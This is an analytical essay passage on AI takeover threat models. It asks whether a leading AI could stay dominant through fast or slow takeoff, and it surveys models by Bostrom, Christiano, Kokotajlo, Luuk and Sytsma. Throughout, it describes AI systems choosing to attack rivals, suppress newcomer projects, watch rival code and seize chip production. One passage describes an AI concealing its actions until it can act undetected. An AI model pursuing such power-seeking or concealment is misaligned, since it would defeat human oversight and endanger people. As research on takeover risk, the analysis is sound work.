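Recent figures on software flaws show why timing may favour attackers anyway. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used an AI model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. The bottleneck then moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and fixing them. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Receipts Are In*, fixes took two weeks on average, and maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that the project had disclosed to them. Attackers, meanwhile, have become faster. In 2018, the first attack came an average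 of 63 days after a fix, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* now puts the average at about seven days before the fix.

Much of the delay in defence comes from overworked people. An AI that could rewrite its own software might avoid that delay, but cost could then become the obstacle. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that running the best AI may become too expensive for defenders, who have to protect everything, while attackers can still afford to aim it at one weak spot.

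Layered defences could shift the balance toward the defender. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models an attacker that must get through several layers before the defender detects it. If AI speeds up both sides equally, each attempt has the same chance of success as before, and the attacker gains only by making more attempts in the same period. A few extra layers can make up for that. If detecting the attacker takes about as long as breaching one layer, roughly twenty layers hold against millions of independent attempts, and holding against trillions does not take many more.

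### What changes when the AIs can choose

In the later models, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each AI choose the action with the best expected result. The leader attacks if

*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

where *p* is its estimate of the chance of success. Suppose winning is worth 100 to it, leaving the rival alone 50 and a failed attack 0. It attacks if *p* is above 50%. If a failed attack is worth 40, because retaliation would be mild, a chance above 17% is enough. The authors expect winning to be worth far more than the alternatives, so in their view the leader will almost always attack unless failure is very costly. The second AI will almost always defend, because the cost of preparing is small next to the cost of being destroyed.

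Letting each AI choose whether to attack or defend changes little. The second AI's attack succeeds only if its attack time plus its lag behind the leader is shorter than the leader's defence time, and the leader may strike first while the second AI prepares. Uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. An AI that knows there is a six-month gap but sees only a 50% chance that it is ahead has less chance of winning, by its own estimate, and more reason to fear an attack, so it favours defence.

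Additional rivals make attack less attractive too, because the leader has to divide its resources and beat all of them. If it had an independent 92% chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have only a 66% chance of beating all five. The rivals could also have different weaknesses, which would make the attacks take longer to prepare.

The paper discusses bargaining but leaves it out of its models. According to the paper, the second AI probably would not gain from making concessions, since the leader could accept them and still attack later. An agreement might hold if the two AIs had a lot to gain from trade, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

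### One newcomer after another

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model only one round and leave repeated rounds to future work. A dominant AI that had dealt with its existing rivals might still face a long series of new human projects, and we can extend the condition to those projects.

At first glance, newcomers look easy to stop. If a new AI begins its takeoff ten years after the leader did, the lag is ten years, and the attack time is surely shorter than that. But the leader cannot attack an AI that does not exist yet, so it can't use most of those ten years against this particular newcomer. The clock has to start again when the newcomer's takeoff begins. From then on, the leader must notice the newcomer and strike before its defence is ready:

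detection time + attack time < newcomer's takeoff time + newcomer's defence time

Takeoff time no longer cancels out here, because the leader finished its own takeoff long ago. Suppose the leader needs 20 days from the start of a newcomer's takeoff to notice it and 10 more to strike, and the newcomer needs 10 days after its takeoff to put up a defence. If the newcomer's takeoff lasts 100 days, the leader has 80 days to spare. If it lasts 5 days, the leader is 15 days too late. A short takeoff can help the leader against its existing rivals, but it leaves the leader less time to react to each new one.

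The leader could gain time by finding the rival project while people were still building the AI. But the conflict would then be between an AI and people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think their model suits such conflicts poorly, because lag and takeoff time have no natural meaning when applied to people and the fighting would look more like a conventional war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein instead uses a bargaining model, and argues that it would be especially hard for the two sides to judge each other's strength and to make credible promises.

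If we still assume that a completed defence stops every attack, and the leader has already completed its own, a newcomer that completes its defence in time limits the leader's control but does not endanger it. The newcomer becomes dangerous if the outcome of an attack depends instead on relative capability and the newcomer can catch up. The leader would then face another rival, which it had already failed to stop.

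If each newcomer has the same independent chance *q* of getting that far, the chance that at least one of *N* newcomers does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose *q*, each newcomer's chance of success, is 8%, the highest chance of survival that the paper's sample figures allow for the second AI. This is only an illustration, because those figures are for two AIs months apart. The chance that at least one newcomer succeeds is then 57% after ten newcomers and 81% after twenty. To keep the total risk below 1% over a hundred newcomers, the leader would have to hold *q* to about one in ten thousand.

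The total risk can stay well below 100% even if newcomers keep appearing. If one appears every year and *q* starts at 8% but halves annually, the chance that any newcomer ever succeeds is only about 15%. If *q* stays at 8%, one will almost certainly succeed eventually. A leader that keeps pulling ahead might therefore face only a few risky years, while one that has stopped improving would have to keep defeating newcomers indefinitely.

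Newcomers' chances of success may not be independent. If they all tried the same approach, the leader might stop them all in the same way, or fail against them all. They might also learn from earlier failures. Lohn models attackers who learn, and finds that a defender can still keep them out because each attempt is another chance to catch them. With 15 layers of defense that each take 20 attempts to break and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is below 5%. But Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn and that the defender repairs every broken layer after catching an attacker. If people could pass on the lessons of a failed project, the next one would have a better chance of succeeding.

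## Fast takeoff and a short period of danger

A leader that quickly gained a lead no rival could close would have few newcomers to defeat. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the best-known argument that a project could gain such a lead. It compares the length of a takeoff with the usual time gap between competing projects. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the first project completes its takeoff before the second begins.

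### The gap between competing projects

To judge how large the gap might be, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union in technologies that both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
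| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom describes the gaps as very approximate. (The 36 months for the fusion bomb appear to run to a Soviet test in November 1955, because the 1953 device had a less advanced design.)

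Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical, so two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. With a moderate takeoff, either outcome is quite possible, and with a slow one, several projects would probably go through it together. If we treat the six gaps as a rough sample, a one-week takeoff would have ended before the second project began in all six races, a three-month takeoff in five, a one-year takeoff in three and a four-year takeoff in two. But six races is a small sample, and none of the gaps is between four months and three years, so it is a poor guide to takeoffs of a year or two.

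These were also big engineering projects, whereas AI is largely software. Bostrom's closer comparison is public-key cryptography. Academic researchers discovered two of its most important methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s and kept them secret. A lead in software could therefore last for years without rivals knowing they were behind.

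Followers can narrow the gap by copying the leader. In many of the six races, the second project benefited from espionage and published work. Bostrom compares such a follower to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Copying stops helping if the follower falls too far behind, because the leader's newest methods may depend on tools and knowledge the follower lacks. A leading AI could also keep secrets better than a company, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

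Bostrom thinks a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch the leader's work closely. In the comments on Grace's summary, Larks asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Daniel Filan replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would lose, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. Those delays could be short, so this part of the argument depends heavily on how well the leader protects its code.

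A takeoff that lasts longer than the leader's head start can still leave one project far ahead, if most of the improvement comes late. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI doubles in capability every 18 months until crossover, when it starts to do most of the work of improving itself. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of crossover the AI is a thousand times as capable. A rival six months behind has about 80% of the leader's capability when the leader reaches crossover, but only about an eighth seventeen months later.

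*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a gentler curve, on which racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan scores capability from 0 to 1 and assumes that by the end AI makes research ten times as fast for the same computing power. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. By Gan's formulas, a rival six months behind trails by 0.10 when its own takeoff begins and by 0.71 when the leader finishes. On a curve of this shape, then, a takeoff three times as long as the gap still leaves the leader far ahead. The 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as an estimate.

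### Whether a lead of months is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that if AI improves explosively, it is "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

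Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years, which is about what Aschenbrenner suggests, would give as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. A three-month lead would give the same advantage only if military research ran at about a hundred times its normal pace, so the claim about months needs a separate argument. Aschenbrenner argues that the first superintelligent systems might disable older militaries, for instance by hacking, even before the systems were widely deployed. That is possible, but the Gulf War is not evidence for it.

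Iraq's government survived its defeat in the war, and the winners spent much of the next twelve years on inspections, sanctions and air patrols because they feared it would rebuild its weapons. An AI that had beaten humanity just as easily could still face years of similar work.

### How fast takeoff now looks

Bostrom's argument is strongest if takeoff lasts only weeks. AI progress has sped up in 2026, but the evidence so far does not show that takeoff would be that fast.

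In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI software without more chips, would compress AI progress. They put the probability that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year at about 60%, and the probability that more than ten years would at about 20%. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, from better software and more computing power combined. Their model covers only the period after AI has fully automated AI research. It also leaves out growth in the supply of chips, which would speed up progress further. In reply to critics, Davidson accepted that the model's range for how far software can improve should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

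Direct measurements of AI speeding up its own development now exist for one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but considered that share very uncertain.

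The result surprised some forecasters. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The result also has limits, several of which METR pointed out. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

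Doubling the pace of AI development makes a six-month lead worth about what a one-year lead was worth before. That helps the leader, but a takeoff measured in weeks would be far faster. People also still direct the work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

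OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss also point to faster progress. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and loss falls as its predictions improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and the company's models are now below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the fall accelerated steeply in 2026.

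That acceleration probably exaggerates the change in overall progress. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. The recent fall therefore looks steep partly because the earlier line was flat. Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

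Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI credits long-term investment in research and computing for most of the fall in loss, and automation for only part, so the fall is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than METR's findings at Anthropic. Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI itself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Small changes in loss can also bring large jumps in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and it began to get solutions after moving to a model with a loss of about 0.76. If abilities that matter in a conflict arrived as suddenly, even a short lead could give a large advantage for a while.

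Benchmark scores and loss do not directly measure how well AI chooses experiments. This skill could matter a great deal if computing power limits AI research because, as *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* explains, a researcher with good taste learns more from the same amount of computing. Researchers have studied this skill less than engineering. The title describes the models of its time and may no longer be accurate.

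Some evidence points to slower progress. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that real research is much messier. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's systems can complete with 80% success in the company's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts predicted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Some of the earlier acceleration therefore came from a new invention rather than from AI doing AI research, and such an invention can speed up progress without starting a self-sustaining loop.

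Paul Christiano, who made a well-known case for slow takeoff in 2018, said in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research, and that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". This figure is a judgement, and Christiano says that no quantitative model or set of similar past events can supply one. These views can be consistent with the 2018 case, since a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's economic test may still last only a few years.

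Christiano defines a takeover as the point at which AI systems pursue their own goals and people have no more hope of stopping them than one person has of stopping the American military. An AI could have that much power over people and still be vulnerable to a second AI. The period of danger might therefore begin with a takeover within three years, but how soon it ended would depend on what the AI did next.

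### Brains before factories

The full version of Bostrom's table also lists countries that got a fission bomb later: Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. North Korea's bomb was still dangerous, even though it came 61 years after the first one and the United States was far ahead in almost every technology. A fast takeoff ends the period of danger only if it also makes the leader safe from latecomers like these.

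A fast takeoff might not shorten the period of danger, because intelligence could grow faster than control of factories, energy and weapons. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions by how much of AI production is automated. In a software explosion, AI improves only the software that runs on existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also improves chip technology. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build the chips and the factories that make them, which requires rapid growth across much of industry.

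Davidson and colleagues think explosions that involve hardware might start more gradually but could eventually become very fast. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion to spread it over many countries and industries. So the quickest way for one AI to get far ahead in intelligence also changes the physical world least. After a software explosion alone, the leader could still depend on power stations and chip factories run by people.

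Aschenbrenner thinks economies could grow by tens of percent a year once robots do the physical work. At 30% a year, industry would take almost nine years to grow tenfold and about seventeen and a half to grow a hundredfold. Even if it doubled every year, hundredfold growth would take more than six years. Suppose the leader started with as much industry as people still had, people's industry didn't grow, and the leader needed a hundredfold advantage to be safe. The period of danger would then last between six and eighteen years, even if the software takeoff had lasted two weeks.

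The leader might not have to build so much, since taking over factories could be much quicker than building them. Christiano and the commenter diegocaleiro debated a similar point under Grace's summary in 2014. Christiano estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He also thought other people were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs. Diegocaleiro replied that a project would need to control only a well-chosen part of the economy. For an AI trying to prevent new rivals, chip production would be an obvious choice. Controlling it would slow new projects, but the leader would be safe only while it kept control or people could not rebuild.

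### Experiments that take time

A dominant AI may also need new technology to become safe from newcomers, and inventing it may require experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, by Hendrik Luuk, argues that intelligence helps most on the tasks that take longest anyway. In its simulation, a superintelligence had a 1.8-fold advantage over a regular agent on an easy task and a 7.5-fold advantage on a hard one.

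Luuk's model explains the pattern. An agent picks the best available idea with probability β, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *f* of the ideas would work, its chance of picking one that does is

β + (1 − β)*f*

The superintelligent agent has a β of 0.9 and the regular agent a β of 0.1. When half of the ideas would work, their chances of finding a good idea are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligent agent finds one 1.7 times as fast. When one idea in ten would work, the chances are 0.91 and 0.19, and it is 4.8 times as fast. The advantage never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two β values, however rare good ideas become.

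Both agents need the same time to test an idea. Even an agent that always chooses correctly needs 902 units of time to finish in the simulated physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one, because each physical test takes 100 times as long. Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a fast takeoff through physical inventions, since intelligence can save little time on easy problems, and progress on hard ones can be slow even with a large advantage in intelligence. If a dominant AI needed eight rounds of physical tests to make itself safe and each round took three months, the period of danger would last at least two years, whatever the speed of takeoff.

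The ceiling of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose for β, so it is not a discovery about real AI. Luuk's agents also cannot invent a faster test or learn by reasoning alone, and they have no competitors. A superintelligence could probably do better than the model allows, but it would be surprising if it could do without slow experiments altogether.

Luuk accepts that purely digital work can avoid the bottleneck. This exception could make matters worse for a dominant AI, because a newcomer might quickly become dangerous by improving its own software while the leader was still waiting for the physical experiments it needed to get beyond rivals' reach.

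### A fast takeoff for newcomers too

If newcomers can take off as fast as the leader did, the leader has less time to react to each one and has to watch more closely for as long as the period of danger lasts.

How much more closely the leader must watch depends on how long it needs to respond. Suppose it checks every place where a new project could be, and can recognise a project only once the new AI's takeoff has begun. If the newcomer needs a time *u* to become dangerous and the leader needs a time *a* to respond, the checks can be at most *u* − *a* apart. With a response time of one week, the checks can be 103 weeks apart if the newcomer needs two years, but only one week apart if it needs two weeks. A takeoff that is 52 times as fast therefore requires checks 103 times as often. If the newcomer needs only a week, periodic checks are not enough, and the leader has to watch continuously,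 respond faster or stop projects before takeoff.

The table shows how many rounds of checks the leader needs before the window closes, again with a response time of one week.

| Window | Time a newcomer needs | Longest time between checks | Rounds of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2 years | 103 weeks | 10 |
| 20 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week | 20 |
| 20 years | 2 weeks | 1 week | 1,040 |

If everything except the response time speeds up 52-fold, the window shrinks from 20 years to 20 weeks and the total number of rounds only doubles. Fast software with slow industry is the worst combination for an AI trying to stay dominant. If slow factories and experiments keep the window open for 20 years while newcomers can rise in two weeks, the leader needs about a hundred times as many rounds as in the slow case.

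A serious AI project would often leave traces before takeoff. Bostrom notes that capable AI researchers have usually published papers, spoken at conferences or earned degrees, and that following a few well-funded projects is much easier than preventing all AI work everywhere. In 2014, he thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it required only a personal computer. Today's leading models need huge data centres, which are far easier to find. A secret project could still pose as ordinary software development, and only careful analysis of its code would reveal its purpose. Bostrom expected a shortage of skilled analysts to limit such checks to a few suspects. A dominant AI that could run many copies of itself might be able to check many more, if it had access to their code.

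Human governments face a milder form of the same difficulty. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments of AI would be too slow if transformative systems appeared in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, and consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant one for rapid gains in capability. A dominant AI that had just gone through a fast takeoff would need to monitor rival AI development much more closely than that from its first weeks in power, before it had time to build much of the equipment for doing so.

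## Slow takeoff and leads that last or fade

If takeoff is slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead for new projects to become harmless. Christiano's 2018 case for slow takeoff starts from two premises. The first is that a crude version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will probably build the crude version first. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would affect the world almost as much. If both premises hold, the first AI that could have overpowered the world of 2018 will arrive in a world where companies, governments and armies already have AI that is nearly as good.

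### A leader among near-equals

Christiano thinks this argument fits most of the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The difference between people and chimpanzees is harder to reconcile with it. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees are far worse at making technology. If AI had to cross a similar threshold, the last version before it might be nearly useless and the next one could dominate. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things. AI companies will try to make every version as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

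Yudkowsky has replied that a system can share 95% of a later system's design and have less than a tenth of its effect. Regulation might keep weaker AI out of much of the economy until stronger AI arrives. Behaviour can also change abruptly while ability grows smoothly. For example, an AI that could hide 95% of what it did would have reason to wait until it was sure of hiding everything, and then act. If Yudkowsky is right, several laboratories might have AI nearly equal to the leading system without this having made the rest of the world any harder to overpower.

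Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be slow. In a comment under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a writer who appears to be Christiano raised the probability of a fast takeoff, as measured by economic doublings, from 30% to between 40 and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for cases near the boundary between fast and slow, and the most abrupt scenarios got less than 10%.

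Christiano had already argued in 2014 that a small project would struggle to outweigh everyone else. After a thousandfold gain in productivity, a billion-dollar project would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought it would need a 10,000-fold gain, and added under Grace's summary that even this would leave it with only a modest fraction of total output. If the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, a billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is a tenth of it.

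AI budgets are much larger than in 2014, so a project now needs a smaller gain. A project that spends $100 billion a year needs only a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. But a slow takeoff raises everyone's productivity. If the rest of the economy became ten times as productive in the meantime, the project would need a thousandfold gain to end up with the same tenth of the economy.

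Christiano saw one way a small firm could quickly gain most of the world's resources. If AI research suddenly became by far the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The same change would matter much less if it were gradual, presumably because everyone else would have time to invest in AI research too. Without some rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

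### Thirty years of progress in three

A leader with sufficiently advanced technology might not need more resources than the rest of the world combined. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a single project could still become able to take over the world.

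The argument starts with how much a thirty-year lead mattered in the industrial era. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning about 90% of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. No country ever got thirty years ahead of all the others, but one that had could probably have conquered them. If progress runs 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years should be enough, and if it runs 100 times faster, 0.3 years should be.

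Critics pointed out that the Germany of 1939 depended on fuel and other imports that the world of 1910 could not have supplied in the same quantities. They also noted that the United States had roughly a thirty-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan in 2001, yet the war ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have seized western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed, but he was unsure what the Afghan case implied for AI.

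A project can get years ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, as Kokotajlo shows with a simple model. Suppose ten projects each make ten discoveries a year, and nine of them publish everything while the tenth publishes nothing. After a year, the tenth project has all 100 discoveries, though it made only ten of them, and the others have 90 each. If having more discoveries also makes research faster, the gap grows more quickly.

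This works only if the project can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to increase only a little during a slow takeoff, because the projects would still consist of people working in companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thinks an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project.

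The project also has to survive without selling anything that others could copy. Kokotajlo noted in 2019 that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. Investors or a government might likewise fund a leading project despite its losses for about five years.

Critics doubted that this could continue in a fast-growing economy. A project that sells its technology can spend the income on more research and chips, while the backers of a project that sells nothing soon become poor relative to everyone else. But a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as search engine companies do. A government could also tax the booming AI industry to pay for a secret project of its own.

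In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The leader is a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which would require progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in that era. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and it reaches the crucial 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. Kokotajlo put the probability that one project or AI would become able to take over the world at 30% or more, and made no claim about whether it would try.

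The historical comparison also involves great powers, which already had a large share of the world's resources. A country with an eighth of world output has to double its output three times to match the whole, while a project with a hundred-thousandth has to double about seventeen times. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up, but he disagreed about companies.

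Small groups have sometimes taken control of much larger ones. In the comments on Grace's summary, Joshua Fox gave the example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each begun by a few hundred men. SteveG attributed much of their success to disease and the capture of leaders, and another commenter pointed out that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI would have human allies too, and might advise one side in a war between people. On this view, a project's share of world output is a poor measure of how close it is to taking over. But an AI that won through human allies could end up in charge of a world still full of capable people, many of them with their own AI systems.

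### Leads in time and leads in ideas

Kokotajlo later concluded that the 2019 argument contained a serious mistake, a confusion between the number of private ideas a project holds and the time its rivals would need to catch up. The table shows how the two relate if progress in the industrial era meant ten new ideas a year.

| Pace of progress | New ideas a year | Lead in time from 300 private ideas | Private ideas needed for a three-year lead |
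|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial era | 10 | 30 years | 30 |
| 10 times faster | 100 | 3 years | 300 |
| 100 times faster | 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3,000 |

A project that is three years ahead at the old pace has 30 private ideas. Once progress is ten times as fast, its rivals can find 30 ideas in less than four months. The historical comparison requires a three-year lead at the new pace, so the project needs ten times as many private ideas. Keeping a three-year lead through this speedup is almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo had assumed that a project could start with a lead of up to three years and keep it.

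Kokotajlo gives the example of two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each speeds up by three metres per second every second, the leading car is 13.5 metres ahead when the other sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. The distance keeps growing, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. The cars represent projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves.

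If most discoveries are public, the leader and its rival are like two cars pushed by the same strong wind. The distance between them grows only slightly, but they cover it in less and less time. A 30-metre lead is worth three seconds at 10 metres per second and one second at 30 metres per second. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader produces 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public research.

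*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters share the common belief that any gap in capability will grow at an ever faster pace once AI does most of the research. The gap between the two cars grows this way while the lead in time stays the same. With enough shared progress, the lead in time can even shrink. The doctrine therefore depends on how much of its progress the leader can keep to itself, as well as on how fast AI improves.

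One reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo agreed that it might, and called the model rough. The original historical claim gives this view some support, because leads of 30 years at the industrial pace, three years at ten times that pace and 0.3 years at a hundred times that pace all amount to 300 ideas.

If 300 private ideas are always enough for a decisive strategic advantage, a project that starts with 30 needs 270 more, however fast research moves. Suppose that 10% of its new ideas are private and its rivals make no private discoveries. It then needs 27 years at 100 new ideas a year, but only 2.7 years at 1,000. If 30% are private, it needs nine years at the slower pace and about eleven months at the faster one. Kokotajlo's similar fallback position is that a single company doing 30% of the strategically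 relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain such an advantage.

The correction may therefore have conceded too much, but it is unclear whether a fixed number of private ideas would remain decisive as the shared stock grows. If each idea makes its owner 1% more powerful, 300 private ideas multiply the leader's power by about 20, however large the shared stock is. If power is proportional to the number of ideas, 300 private ones add 30% to a shared stock of 1,000 but only 3% to a shared stock of 10,000. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth. Kokotajlo hoped for historical data on whether the lead needed for dominance has shortened as discoveries have sped up.

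### When an economic lead feeds itself

Besides keeping its ideas private, a leader can sustain its lead by earning more from its AI, buying more hardware and improving faster as a result. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study by Sytsma (2026), examines when this feedback loop outpaces the forces that normally help followers catch up. In Sytsma's terms, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when its economy's own feedback widens its lead so quickly that the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. This does not imply that the leader could conquer the follower, and the advantage need not be permanent.

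The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. If hardware is plentiful, the model comes down to two equations once the initial head start has passed (with simpler symbols than Sytsma's):

d*x*/d*t* = *b*₁*z* − *f*₁*x*

d*z*/d*t* = *b*₂*x* − *f*₂*z*

Here *x* is the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, both measured as logarithms. The rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ describe how quickly each gap would fade by itself as the follower copies and invests. A rate of 0.14 halves a gap in about five years. The other two numbers describe feedback. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI (*b*₁), and better AI leads to wider use (*b*₂). If both gaps would fade by themselves, the lead still grows when

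*b*₁*b*₂ > *f*₁*f*₂

In one of Sytsma's examples, both fading rates are 0.2, so either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. But both feedback terms are 0.9. Their product, 0.81, is far more than the product of the fading rates, 0.04, so the lead grows, and this does not require an AI to improve itself.

A shortage of hardware changes the condition, because the leader can learn only from AI that it has enough chips to run. The lead then grows if

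*b*₁*m* > *f*₁(*f*₃ − *m*)

where *m* is how strongly extra income speeds up the growth of hardware and *f*₃ is the rate at which a hardware lead fades. In another of Sytsma's examples, *b*₁ is 0.2, *b*₂ is 0.4, *m* is 0.05 and all three fading rates are 0.15. With plentiful hardware the lead would grow, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225. When hardware is scarce it slowly fades, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. A shortage of chips can thus protect the follower, unless the leader reinvests so heavily that its hardware becomes a further advantage.

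A lead in quality can also widen directly if better AI does better AI research. In the equations, *f*₁ then becomes negative, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and most other quantities drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's in 39% of runs when the head start was three months and investment responded slowly, and in 62% when the head start was two years and investment responded quickly.

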